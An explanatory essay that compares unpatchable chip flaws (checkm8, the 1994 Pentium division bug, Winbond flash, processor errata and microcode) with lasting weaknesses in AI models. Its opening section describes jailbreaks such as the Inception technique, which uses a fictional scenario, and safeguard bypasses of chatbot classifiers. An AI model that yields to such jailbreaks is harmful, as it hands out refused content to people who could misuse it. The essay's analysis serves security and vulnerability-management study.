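# Unpatchable Hardware Flaws as a Comparison for Flaws in AI Models

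## What makes a flaw unpatchable, in a chip and in a model

A hardware flaw is unpatchable when the manufacturer cannot remove it from chips that people already own. Software companies fix most mistakes with an update, but chip companies often cannot, because much of a chip's behavior depends on circuits and code permanently set at the factory. Engineers have dealt with such flaws since at least the 1990s, mostly by working around them. AI models also have known weaknesses that their developers have not managed to remove, and security researchers have begun to ask whether the experience with chips can help in dealing with them.

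The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes security warnings, has described one flaw in a chip and one in a model. Its December 2019 note by Hatleback, Dormann and Manion covers checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of iPhones from the 4S to the X. The boot ROM is the first code that a device runs, and it is stored in read-only memory inside the processor. Someone who plugs the phone into a computer while it starts can exploit a mistake in that code to run their own software. Because this memory is read-only, Apple cannot correct the mistake with an update. The only remedy that Hatleback and colleagues could guarantee was a device with a different chip.

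The AI example is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes Inception, a technique that uses a made-up scenario to get a range of chatbots past their safety rules. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item that draws on an IEEE Spectrum article, a researcher reported Inception to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Anthropic marked it "resolved". The researcher tried again a few days before the company's stock-market listing in November 2026 and says that exactly the same prompts still worked.

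That is one person's account, reported second-hand. The researcher also thinks even a crude blacklist would have caught the prompts, so the episode may show neglect as much as any deep property of language models. A case at OpenAI is more informative. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reports that the British firm Mindgard found a way to make ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images. OpenAI added safeguards, but Mindgard's researchers say they then found other ways around them.

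### The layers of a computer

A computer has layers, each running on the ones below it. Whether a flaw can be repaired depends first on which layer it is in.

| Layer, from the bottom up | What it is | Can the maker change it after sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The transistors and wiring of the chip | No |
| Boot ROM | The first code the device runs, part of the chip from manufacture | No |
| Microcode | Low-level instructions inside the processor | In part: an update that loads at start-up can override some of it |
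| Firmware | Software that runs a component, such as a phone's cellular modem | Usually |
| Operating system | Windows, Android, iOS and the like | Yes |
| Application | Browsers, mail programs, games | Yes |

An iPhone's boot ROM is read-only for security, as Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* makes fairly clear. The boot ROM contains a public key, a number it uses to check whether Apple signed the next program to run, the bootloader. The bootloader then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, in the same way. Nothing checks the boot ROM itself, which Apple describes as "implicitly trusted". If an update could rewrite the boot ROM, an attacker might find a way to rewrite it too, and all the later checks would be worthless. But because the boot ROM can't be rewritten, a programming mistake in it lasts as long as the phone does.

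Warning the manufacturer in advance does not make a boot ROM flaw easier to fix in devices already sold. In June 2026 a research team published usbliter8, a boot ROM attack on a later generation of Apple chips. 9to5Mac reports that the team had shared its findings with Apple beforehand and thanked Apple's security staff for a prompt response. The affected phones that people already owned remained vulnerable.

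### The layers of a deployed model

The foundation of an AI model is its weights, which are set by training. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation, and the weights are its billions of adjustable numbers. They start out random. A training program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, and computes a single number L for how wrong the prediction was. For every weight w, the program then calculates which direction of small change would reduce L, and moves the weight a little that way: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. This procedure, called gradient descent, is repeated over enormous quantities of text. Further rounds adjust the weights towards good behaviour, which includes refusing dangerous requests. Engineers never write rules into the weights, so when a model gives out instructions that it should have refused, there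 is no faulty line of code to find.

A chatbot's provider puts more layers around the weights. The system prompt is a set of instructions placed before every conversation, and the provider can rewrite it in minutes. Classifiers are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they rate as harmful. Tools and permissions determine what the model can act on, such as whether it can read a user's email or run code.

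Providers make most of their visible repairs in these outer layers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. But a model can keep running when its classifier is off. Loupia reported in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) that Anthropic's filters against conversations about biological weapons were off for eleven months on platforms its contractors used.

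The tools layer is ordinary software with ordinary bugs. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws that the security firm Alt Security found in programs built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. The five flaws the firm had made public already had fixes, but many of those it had reported privately did not yet.

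All this describes a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers. The provider can change any layer at any time, including the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them without the outer layers, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Fix, mitigation and replacement

Security engineers have standard terms for ways of responding to a flaw, though the terms fit software better than chips. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) examines how the usual routines for handling software flaws would work for flaws in machine learning. It defines a fix as either a patch that removes the vulnerable code or the retirement of the vulnerable system. A mitigation leaves the code in place but reduces the flaw's impact, for example by splitting up a network so that an intruder cannot get far, or by filtering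 the traffic that reaches the vulnerable code.

By that definition, replacing the phone is a fix for checkm8. Hatleback and colleagues list a new device under the heading "Solution". Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, which covers usbliter8, calls the move to newer hardware "the most effective mitigation". Using "fix", "solution" and "mitigation" for the same remedy obscures what matters most to the owner, which is whether the product they paid for gets better.

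A fix removes the flaw from the product. A mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. A replacement swaps the product for another one, whether by recall, exchange or withdrawal. An unpatchable flaw is one without a fix in this narrow sense, so the remaining options are to mitigate it, replace the product or accept the flaw. The line between a fix and a replacement is less clear for hosted models. A provider that retrains a model and serves the new weights under the old name has replaced the part that contained the flaw, and only testing can show whether the new weights contain it too.

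### How general the mistake is

Spring and colleagues also sort flaws into four levels, according to how general the mistake is:

- **Configuration.** The software is sound and someone has set it up badly. An administrator might leave the `/bin` directory of a Linux machine, which holds basic system programs, open for any user to write to.
- **Implementation.** One product's code contains a mistake, such as a buffer overflow (data spilling past the memory set aside for it) in the machine-learning library TensorFlow.
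- **Protocol.** The mistake lies in an agreed way of exchanging information, so every product that follows the agreement inherits it. TLS, which encrypts web traffic, has had flaws of this sort.
- **Algorithm.** The underlying procedure is weak, and so is whatever relies on it. MD5 turns any file into a short fingerprint, and researchers found practical ways to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

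A flaw's level is separate from the layer that holds it. The mistake behind checkm8 is a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. This is a common implementation flaw, and in a web browser an update would remove it. The checkm8 flaw is permanent because it is in the chip's boot ROM, which can't be rewritten after manufacture.

Trained models have flaws at the level of the algorithm. The main example in Spring and colleagues is a CERT/CC note about gradient descent. An attacker can craft inputs, known as adversarial examples, that make a classifier trained by this method give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. Spring and colleagues compare gradient descent with floating-point arithmetic, the way computers handle fractions, which has well-known errors that programmers know how to handle safely. They knew of no secure method for training by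 gradient descent. Several people at CERT/CC, including some who co-wrote the paper, leaned towards calling the problem a general weakness rather than a vulnerability, partly because the only known remedy was to build defences around the model.

A flaw can be unpatchable because the maker cannot change the faulty part, or because the maker does not know what to change. Apple seems to know how to avoid the mistake behind usbliter8, since its chips from the A14 onwards appear to have the relevant setting right, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, but it cannot fix the older chips. Anthropic can change every weight in Claude, but it does not know which weights to change, or to what values, so that no rewording of a forbidden request gets through. Spring and colleagues wrote that researchers had the same problem with the models of 2020, because they could not isolate the root cause of a given vulnerability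 and so did not know what to alter.

Retraining sometimes deals with a flaw. Spring and colleagues mention one in Face ID, Apple's face-recognition lock, which Apple addressed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple released no details of its response, so outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw is gone or only harder to exploit.

### The comparison with Spectre

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with chips explicit. It shares an author, Nathan VanHoudnos, with the 2020 paper. It argues that people who red-team AI models, attacking them on their owners' behalf to find weaknesses, should join forces with people who do the same for ordinary computer systems. Its reason is that attackers take the easiest path through a system, whether or not that path involves AI. This is its answer to the objection that AI and conventional software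 differ in kind and need separate institutions.

Unpatchable flaws are a difficulty for this plan. A small change to the code often fixes a software vulnerability, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues write that researchers had studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for over a decade, with little progress on making the classifiers robust.

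They reply that computer security has already dealt with this, and they cite Spectre and the Border Gateway Protocol as precedents. Spectre is a class of attacks that leak secrets by exploiting the way processors guess which instructions will be needed and run them early. The Border Gateway Protocol, which routes traffic between the networks of the internet, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. In such cases, they say, the industry patches known attacks where it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder to carry out, and relies on several layers of defence.

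They conclude from this that AI designers should build systems that do not depend on the model being perfectly secure, and should put layers of security around it. They also advise people who record flaws to distinguish a class of flaw from its particular variants. Conventional security does this with two catalogues. An entry in Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) names a type of mistake, such as the buffer overflow, while a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number identifies one specific flaw in one product. An unpatchable weakness of AI models would then count as a class, and each working attack as a separate vulnerability.

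Disclosure may also need to allow more time and involve more parties. Sinha and colleagues cite a flaw that let attackers extract training data. OpenAI patched it after a report, but Google later released models with the same flaw. They think developers cannot mitigate flaws in open models at all after release. They are more hopeful about AI than about internet routing in one respect, because AI systems are not yet locked into insecure designs.

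The passage on Spectre and internet routing is only a paragraph long, in a paper about something else. Spelled out as an argument about chips and models, it has three steps:

1. The flaw sits in a layer that nobody can change.
2. Defence therefore has to come from the other layers.
3. Experience with chips shows that defence of this kind keeps the risk tolerable.

Sinha and colleagues nearly state the first two steps and leave the third implicit. They describe how the industry handles Spectre and recommend much the same for AI, which makes sense only if that approach has worked well enough. They give no figures for what it cost or how many attacks it prevented.

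## The Pentium division flaw of 1994 and later decisions to replace or keep faulty chips

A manufacturer that cannot fix a faulty chip can still replace it. In December 1994, Intel agreed to replace its newest processor, the Pentium, which very occasionally made errors in division. The replacements cost Intel $475 million, although it had estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. Chip makers have responded to many other flaws with cheaper measures. The Pentium case suggests that the decision to replace a product may have little to do with the size of the risk.

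### How the divider went wrong

A person doing long division guesses the next digit of the answer, multiplies the divisor by it, subtracts, and repeats with the remainder. The Pentium used a version of this called SRT division. It worked in base 4, so each step produced two binary digits of the answer, compared with one on Intel's previous processor, the 486. Its digits ran from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 3, so a later digit could correct a slightly wrong guess. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) gives an example in decimal. If the answer is 29 and the divider guesses 3 for the first digit instead of 2, it can make the next digit −1, since 30 − 1 = 29.

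Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, sets out the procedure. Both numbers are first scaled to lie between 1 and 2. Call the divisor d, and call the part still to be divided p, the partial remainder. At each step the chip picks a digit q and computes

new p = 4 × (p − q × d).

The answer is the first digit, plus the second divided by 4, plus the third divided by 16, and so on. This works only while p stays between −8/3 × d and 8/3 × d, because the remaining digits can add up to at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …, which is 8/3. Once p leaves that range, no later digits can correct the answer.

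To save time, the Pentium looked up each quotient digit q in a table of 2,048 entries. The row depended on the partial remainder p, rounded down to a multiple of 1/8, and the column on the divisor d, rounded down to a multiple of 1/16. Intel's engineers put 0 in the entries for values that p could never take. Five entries at the upper edge of the table also held 0, but p could take those values, and the entries should have held 2.

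The best-known failing division is 4195835 ÷ 3145727, which an engineer named Tim Coe found. Scaled, the two numbers become 1.000365 and 1.4999995, and the true answer is twice the result of dividing one by the other. Edelman's rules give these steps:

| Step | p | Digit q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.9942 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.9065 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.6259 | −1 |
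| 7 | −0.5036 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.9857 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.9427 | 2 on a sound chip, 0 on a flawed one |

At the ninth step the flawed Pentium looked in the row for 3.875 and the column for 1.4375, found 0, and subtracted nothing. The next p should have been 3.77 and came to 15.77. The chip had room only for values between −8 and 8, so 15.77 wrapped round to −0.23, and the remaining digits described the wrong number. (At the eighth step p was even larger, but the chip's quick reading of p can come out one row too low, and there it landed on a good entry.)

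Dividing 4195835 by 3145727 gives 1.3338204491 on a sound chip and 1.3337390689 on a flawed Pentium, whose answer is wrong from the fifth digit on. Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, suggests a more glaring test, multiplying the answer by 3145727 and subtracting the product from 4195835. The result should be 0, but a flawed Pentium gives 256.

About one in 9 billion divisions of random numbers fails this way. Edelman gives a new proof of Coe and Ping Tak Peter Tang's result that a division can fail only if the divisor has ones in the fifth through tenth binary places after the point. Even then, the chip can reach a bad entry only from the row just below it, and never before the ninth step.

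Intel blamed a script that left out a few entries while copying the table into the chip. Janeba, in *The Pentium Problem*, reports a different story, in which someone wrongly proved that the chip would never use those entries. Shirriff worked out the table from the pattern of transistors he saw under a microscope. He found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless because the chip never reaches them. The positions of all 16 match a mathematical mistake better than a copying error. The chip can read p one row too low, so the engineers had to move some of the table's boundaries down by an eighth. They seem to have moved the top boundary too, which should have stayed where it was.

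The Pentium contained a circuit to test whether the table held the values Intel intended. If Shirriff is right, the table did hold those values, so the test could not have caught the flaw.

Intel fixed new chips by filling every unused table entry with 2, which simplified the table so much that its circuit needed about a third fewer rows of transistors. Intel could not replace the table in chips it had already sold, and it could not work around the flaw with new microcode because the Pentium kept its microcode in read-only memory.

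### From a prime-number calculation to a full exchange

Intel's testers found the flaw around May 1994. The company corrected the design but told nobody outside the company. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Lynchburg, Virginia, found the flaw independently while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. In June 1994 his count of primes disagreed with a published value. He suspected his own program for months, and found a fault in the compiler, the software that translated the program for the machine. He corrected for that fault, but in October a Pentium and a 486 still gave different sums. He traced the discrepancy to a single operation, 1 ÷ 824633702441.

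Nicely then ruled out the other possible causes one at a time. The error appeared in other programming languages and on a colleague's new machine, and he reproduced it on a display model at a Staples store. On 24 October he called Intel's technical support. When it had no answer after six days, he emailed about a dozen writers and computer magazines. One recipient passed the message to an acquaintance, who posted it on an online forum. On 2 November an Intel manager told Nicely that the company already knew about the flaw and had samples of a corrected chip, two of which arrived the next day.

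Other customers had a harder time. The trade paper *Electronic Engineering Times* broke the story on 7 November, and Intel offered replacements to concerned customers but decided to restrict them. According to Shirriff, a customer had to convince an Intel engineer that their work needed the accuracy. CNN covered the story later that month, and on 12 December IBM announced that it would stop shipping computers with Pentiums. About a week later Intel gave in and offered a new chip to anyone who asked. Nicely dates the announcement to 20 December and Shirriff to 19 December. On 17 January 1995 Intel announced the $475 million charge against its earnings.

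Intel recommended a software workaround: programs would check each divisor for the run of ones that could trigger the error and, on finding it, multiply both numbers by 15/16 before dividing. This changes the divisor without changing the answer. In the example above, 1.4999995 becomes about 1.40625, which falls in a column with no bad entry. Nicely put the slowdown at perhaps 20 per cent.

The drawback was that software makers had to rebuild and reship every program. Owners of older programs could switch off the chip's floating-point unit, the circuitry that handles fractions, but this could make a program five or ten times slower, and some would not run at all. Relying on every software maker to update its programs was a weak alternative to a new chip, and this strengthened the case for replacement.

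### One error in 27,000 years, or in 24 days

Intel and IBM published very different estimates of how often the Pentium would give a user a wrong answer. They mostly agreed about how the chip failed, but made different assumptions about how people use computers.

Intel assumed that every pattern of binary digits was equally likely to turn up in a division, which gives one error in 9 billion. It also assumed that an average spreadsheet user performs 1,000 divisions a day. At that pace an error takes 9 million days to arrive. (That is closer to 25,000 years than to the published 27,000, but the difference hardly matters here.)

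IBM Research (1994) objected to both assumptions. Numbers in a spreadsheet are far from random. A computer cannot store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly, so when it subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 the result is slightly under 3, and in binary a number just under 3 contains a long run of ones. The famous divisor 3145727 has the same pattern, since it is one less than 3 × 2²⁰. IBM's researchers added, subtracted, multiplied and divided simple decimal numbers, such as amounts in dollars and cents, and found that between one result in 250 and one in 3,000 would be a dangerous divisor. They settled on one in 1,000 and estimated that one numerator in 100,000 would trigger the error with such a divisor, which makes one bad division in 100 million.

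They assumed a user who recalculates spreadsheets for 15 minutes a day, at nearly 5,000 divisions a second. Such a user would perform 4.2 million divisions a day and encounter an error every 24 days.

Combining each company's error rate with the other's assumption about use shows where the gap comes from:

| Chance that a division fails | 1,000 divisions a day (Intel) | 4.2 million divisions a day (IBM) |
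|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 billion (Intel) | about 25,000 years | about 6 years |
| 1 in 100 million (IBM) | about 270 years | 24 days |

IBM's argument about decimal numbers, the more technical part of its case, raises its estimate of the risk by a factor of 90, while its assumption about how much people calculate raises it by a factor of 4,200. Intel assumed that the average user does as many divisions in a day as IBM's spreadsheet user does in about a fifth of a second of calculation. That seems too few for anyone who used spreadsheets seriously, but IBM's assumption of 15 minutes of continuous calculation every day seems high for most people in 1994.

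Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, studied the flaw himself and concluded that no single error rate was much use. Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports that his rates ranged from one error in 40 billion operations for perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable programs. He called results such as the not-quite-3 above "bruised integers" and found that they could raise the rate to one in a million. The one-in-40-billion rate is for single precision, the shorter of the two common number formats. For double precision, Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, gives the same rate as Intel, one in 9 billion, or one error per 75 minutes of continuous division.

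Nicely and Shirriff both tend to side with Intel. Shirriff considers IBM's examples contrived to trigger the error, and points out that IBM had a competing processor, the PowerPC. Nicely observes that none of roughly a million Pentium users had noticed a problem in over a year of use. Two public machines at his workplace kept their faulty chips. Someone there offered a reward for showing that the flaw had caused an error in ordinary work on these machines, but nobody claimed it in five years.

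This is fairly good evidence that the flaw did little harm, but weaker evidence that errors were rare, because a wrong fifth digit in a spreadsheet looks no different from a correct one. Thomas Nicely caught his error only because he computed every sum in two ways and on more than one kind of machine.

### Why Intel paid

Intel replaced the chips but did not change its mind about the risk. Its newspaper advertisements apologised for how it had handled the matter but still called the flaw "an extremely minor technical problem". Nicely agreed that the flaw was minor. He thought that fewer than one user in ten had any reason for concern, that probably fewer than one in a hundred would be affected, and that correcting the flaw was not worth more than $100 million. He was even more annoyed by Intel's decision to destroy the returned chips, since schools could have used them.

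The number of flawed chips is uncertain. *The Pentium Division Flaw* (Deley, 1995) gives an estimate of two million Pentiums sold, which would make the charge about $240 per chip. That is a lot to spend on an error that, as far as Shirriff can tell, only one person noticed in real use.

Intel's unrestricted replacement offer ended the argument over who needed a new chip. The earlier, restricted offer had required its engineers to judge whether a customer's work was important enough to deserve correct division, and many customers who would never have met the error resented having to ask. Ken Shoemaker, who worked on the Pentium, told Shirriff that he attributed the outcry to how easily people could reproduce the fault. Anyone could type the failing division into the Windows calculator and watch an expensive new computer get it wrong. After seeing that, people were not much reassured by an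 average of 27,000 years between errors. Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, later said that the affair might even have been a net benefit, since it made the Pentium famous and showed that Intel would stand behind its name.

### Other Intel chips, replaced and kept

Intel had handled an earlier arithmetic flaw much more cheaply. Some early 386 processors made mistakes when multiplying 32-bit numbers under certain combinations of temperature, voltage and speed. According to Shirriff, Intel stamped the faulty chips "16 BIT S/W ONLY" and sold them for use with older software that did not need 32-bit multiplication. The flaw led to some embarrassing headlines, but people soon forgot about it. Intel could test each 386 and separate the good chips from the bad, but sorting would not have helped with the Pentium because every chip of the original design had the same hole in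 its table.

In 1997 users learned of another Pentium flaw, known as F00F after the first bytes of the instruction that triggered it. The instruction froze the machine until someone restarted it, a much more obvious failure than a wrong fifth digit in a division result. An operating system update worked around the flaw, and the chips stayed in use.

Physical wear is harder to address with software. In 2011 Intel recalled Cougar Point, a companion chip (or chipset) that connects a processor to disks and other devices, because some of its disk connections could deteriorate with use. An update cannot restore a worn circuit, and waiting would have led to more failures, so Intel supplied a corrected chip.

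Intel chose differently in 2024, when excessive voltage damaged some of its Raptor Lake desktop processors and made them unstable. New microcode reduced the voltage, which protected healthy chips but could not repair damaged ones. Intel extended the warranty for owners of the damaged chips. As under the policy that failed in 1994, Intel exchanged chips only for customers with a reason to ask. But Raptor Lake owners could point to a computer that kept crashing, and did not have to convince Intel, as Pentium owners did, that their calculations were important.

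### A flaw in Winbond's flash memory

The most recent case involves the TPM, a security component that limits how fast anyone can guess a Windows login PIN. Because of this limit, Windows lets people use PINs as short as four digits. Under Microsoft's documented settings, the TPM locks after 32 wrong attempts and then allows one more every ten minutes, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes 69 days.

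In many PCs the TPM is a program inside the processor with no storage of its own, so it keeps its count of wrong guesses on a flash memory chip on the mainboard. The data is encrypted, but a thief can reset the count without reading it, by copying the data and later writing the old copy back. Newer flash chips guard against this with counters that can only go up, and they sign each counter reading with a secret key.

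In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) found that flash chips made by Winbond leak that key when an attacker briefly disturbs their power supply. With the key, a small circuit board wired between the processor and the flash chip can forge any reading. On a laptop with an Intel processor and Winbond flash, they used this to attack BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. They calculated that trying every six-digit PIN would take at most 20 days, compared with 19 years under the documented limit.

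They found a separate flaw in AMD's processor firmware, which never checks that the counter has gone up, so an attacker can block the instruction to increase it. On an AMD laptop, this let them try about four login PINs a minute, enough to get through every four-digit PIN in 40 hours.

The two flaws let a thief do much the same thing, but AMD can fix its flaw with a firmware update, while removing Winbond's takes new hardware. AMD has confirmed its flaw and plans updates for most affected chips by February 2027, according to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026). Werling and colleagues first told Winbond in January 2025 that its chips were open to this kind of interference, and in April 2026 that the key leaked. Winbond replied that its engineers were evaluating the problem and might revise the chip, but it did not promise a fix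 or a date. It has not offered to replace any chips, so there is no replacement cost to compare with Intel's.

The number of affected computers is also hard to estimate. Winbond has over a quarter of the market for this type of flash memory, but not every computer uses the counters, and buyers can rarely find out beforehand which flash chip a laptop contains.

A better chip from Winbond might not help people who already own one of these laptops, because the processor and the flash chip share a permanent key from the factory. When the flash chip in the researchers' Framework laptop failed, they could not fix it by soldering in another, because the processor would not accept a new key. Framework, a company known for repairable computers, told them it could only replace the whole mainboard.

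The remaining option is for other companies to mitigate the flaw. Microsoft has committed to recommending login PINs of at least six digits. A six-digit PIN lengthens the attack from 40 hours to 168 days. Werling and colleagues also think Intel should restore an older protection inside its processors through a firmware update. That protection does not rely on the flash chip, and it withstood their simple attempts to roll back the data.

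### When a chip gets replaced

A company can replace a faulty product only if it has a corrected version. Intel had corrected the Pentium before Nicely sent his first email, and the new chip fitted his old machine, so he had it running at home the day after it arrived. Winbond does not yet have a corrected chip to offer. Intel also did not recall its processors over Spectre, which affected whole generations of chips at once.

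Whether owners can see the fault also matters. The Pentium's error rarely showed in everyday work, but owners could reproduce it on demand, and that was enough to cause a scandal. An owner of a laptop with Winbond flash will never notice anything wrong. To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to open the case, remove the flash chip and wire in a special board, and nobody has reported such an attack outside a laboratory. Few owners are likely to demand a new mainboard because of it, even though a thief who carried out the attack could do them more harm than a division result with a wrong fifth digit.

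Someone also has to pay for replacements. Intel made the Pentium, made the decision alone and could absorb the $475 million cost. In the flash case, Winbond made the faulty part, a laptop maker soldered it to a board that may cost far more than the part, Intel or AMD designed the processor that will not work with a substitute, and Microsoft sets the rules for PINs. None of these companies has an obvious duty to pay the whole cost. Replacing chips is also slow because each one must be exchanged individually, whereas the provider of a hosted AI model can withdraw it from all its users at once.

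These conditions make an exchange possible but don't guarantee it. In early November 1994 Intel already had a corrected chip and the money for an exchange, and anyone could reproduce the fault, but Intel still turned customers away. It gave in after six weeks of bad publicity and after IBM halted shipments of Pentium computers. Nicely feared that if customers now expected an unconditional exchange for every new flaw, chips would cost more and take longer to reach the market, and manufacturers would have even more reason not to disclose the flaws they found.

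## Processor errata, microcode and switches: changing a chip after it is sold

Processors normally go on sale with mistakes in their design, though makers rarely exchange the chips as Intel did in 1994. Makers publish lists of the mistakes they know about. Each entry is called an erratum (plural errata), which AMD (2025), in a guide to one of its server processors, defines as "a deviation from the product's specification". A maker can still change a chip after selling it, by replacing some of its microcode or switching off the faulty part. Both methods rely on mechanisms that the designers built into the chip before they knew what would go wrong.

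A year after the Pentium affair, the trade article *Pentium Pro Debuts with Few Bugs* counted 30 errata in Intel's next processor, a number its headline describes as few. Intel had corrected ten of them in the version then on sale and expected to correct nine more. Intel's main competitors did not publish their errata. Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) wrote that almost every modern processor had tens or even hundreds of design errors that its maker discovered after shipping it.

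The database *RemembERR* collects all 2,563 public errata for Intel's Core processors and AMD's processors from 2008 to 2022. Many entries describe the same mistake in different products. Without duplicates, 1,128 errata remain, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. Some mistakes persisted through 11 generations of chips.

Testing before manufacture misses these mistakes partly because only unusual combinations of events trigger them. According to *RemembERR*, 49 per cent of errata appear only when two or more kinds of trigger occur together, such as a change of power state and a write to a particular control register. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on speeding up processor tests, says that the hardest bugs to find may take more testing than any development schedule allows.

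A mistake marked "fixed" in an errata list has usually been corrected only in a later revision of the chip. Owners of the earlier revision get a workaround at best. *RemembERR* found no suggested workaround for 35.9 per cent of Intel's errata and 28.1 per cent of AMD's. AMD's (2023) guide to its EPYC 7002 server processors, known as Rome, lists 39 errata, all marked "No fix planned". It suggests a workaround for 21 of them and none for the other 18.

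That record looks worse than it is. AMD deletes errata from its lists once it has corrected them, so only uncorrected ones remain. Many of these are also trivial. In one of the 18, an instruction can fail to record a certain arithmetic warning, and AMD expects this to affect no one.

### One entry in AMD's list

The 2025 guide covers the EPYC 9004, a later server processor, and lists 66 errata. AMD added 23 of them in November 2025, almost three years after it first published the guide. Each entry describes the trigger, the possible effect, any workaround, and whether AMD plans a fix.

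Erratum 1485, a fairly serious example, can make a processor fetch the wrong bytes as its next instruction. It can occur when each processor core is running two streams of instructions at once and a security setting that keeps their branch predictions separate is off. The processor must also reach a conditional branch, an instruction that jumps elsewhere in the program if some condition holds. The condition must not hold, and the branch must end exactly at the boundary of a cache line (the block in which the processor fetches memory). The error also requires what AMD calls "a highly specific and detailed set of internal timing conditions".

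The effect is "Unpredictable system behavior", which could mean a crash or a wrong result that nobody notices. The computer's system software may already contain a workaround. If it does not, the operator should set bit 5 of a register called MSRC001_102E to 1. AMD does not explain what this bit does, and it plans no fix.

Such vague wording annoys people who have to keep computers running. In the essay *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015*, an engineer who had worked for a maker of Intel-compatible processors complains that Intel's lists reveal almost nothing about what goes wrong. Intel also reserves the right to remove errata from the public list once it stops selling the affected revision.

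The essay's better argument against leaving rare errors alone is that rarity in ordinary use offers little protection once someone knows how to trigger the error. Intel's estimate for the Pentium assumed random numbers, but an attacker can choose the numbers. In 2015 Ben Serebrin and Jan Beulich found that a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind that cloud companies rent out, could trap an Intel processor in an endless loop of microcode. Any customer could have frozen a machine that other customers were sharing.

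For some errata, AMD changes its instructions to programmers instead of the chip. Erratum 1442 concerns a group of registers that an industry standard places at fixed addresses. The EPYC 9004 lacks the upper halves of three of them, so the registers that follow are at lower addresses than the standard specifies. AMD tells programmers to use the actual addresses, which for several registers are 4 lower than the standard ones. This workaround has no drawback if everyone who writes such software reads the errata list.

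### The core that hangs after 1,044 days

According to erratum 1474 in AMD's Rome guide, a core fails to wake from a deep sleep state called CC6 about 1,044 days after the last restart. AMD says operators can either restart the server before then or disable CC6 by setting three bits to 0.

AMD does not give the cause. Igor's Lab's *AMD's EPYC Rome chips fail after 1,044 days of operation* repeats a theory from a Reddit user, who noticed that a clock running at 2.8 billion ticks a second reaches a round number in binary after 1,042.5 days. The arithmetic is correct. The total is almost exactly 7 × 2⁵⁵, which ends in 55 binary zeros, so a counter reaching its limit is a plausible explanation. It would also explain why AMD did not find the flaw in testing, since chipmakers do not test a processor for three years before selling it.

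Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article for owners of its servers, warns that Windows stops with a blue error screen, while Linux may show no obvious sign of the problem.

Disabling CC6 can also make a processor slower. The *History log of /src/sys/arch/x86/x86/errata.c* for NetBSD, a free operating system, explains that some of these processors reach their highest speed only while half of their cores are in CC6. NetBSD's developers therefore wrote a workaround that leaves CC6 on for the first 1,000 days and then disables it. NetBSD's timer overflows after less than 25 days, so the workaround waits one day a thousand times.

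Igor's Lab suggests that AMD may have decided a fix would cost too much, reduce performance too much, or help too few customers. Any of these would be a reasonable reason to leave the flaw unfixed. Most operators restart their servers more often than every three years to install security updates, and those who don't can schedule a restart.

### How a microcode update works

Programs give a processor instructions such as "add these numbers" or "produce a random number". The processor breaks each instruction into smaller steps, called microinstructions, that operate its circuits. Hardware does this directly for simple instructions, but for complicated ones the processor reads a prepared sequence of microinstructions from memory inside the chip. These sequences are called microcode, and most microcode is stored in read-only memory, like the boot ROM of an iPhone.

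Manufacturers keep the details secret. Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, worked them out for two older families of AMD processors, the K8 and K10, by feeding the chips altered updates and watching how their behaviour changed. An update takes effect in four steps:

1. The computer's start-up software (the BIOS or its successor, UEFI) or the operating system places the update file in memory and gives the processor its address.
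2. The processor checks the file. The K8 and K10 compute only a checksum, which catches accidental damage. Intel has signed its updates cryptographically since 1995 and AMD has used strong protection since 2011, so that later processors should accept only files from their own manufacturer.
3. The processor copies the new microinstructions into a small writable memory, the patch memory. It also fills a set of match registers, each of which holds one address in the read-only microcode.
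4. Whenever the processor reaches one of those addresses, it continues in the patch memory instead. The new sequence might check an instruction's inputs for a dangerous value, deal with that case itself, and return to the original microcode for everything else.

The read-only microcode never changes, and the patch memory loses its contents whenever the processor resets, so the computer has to load the update again at every start. Strictly speaking, an update is therefore a mitigation, though it can hide a flaw so completely that the owner has no reason to care.

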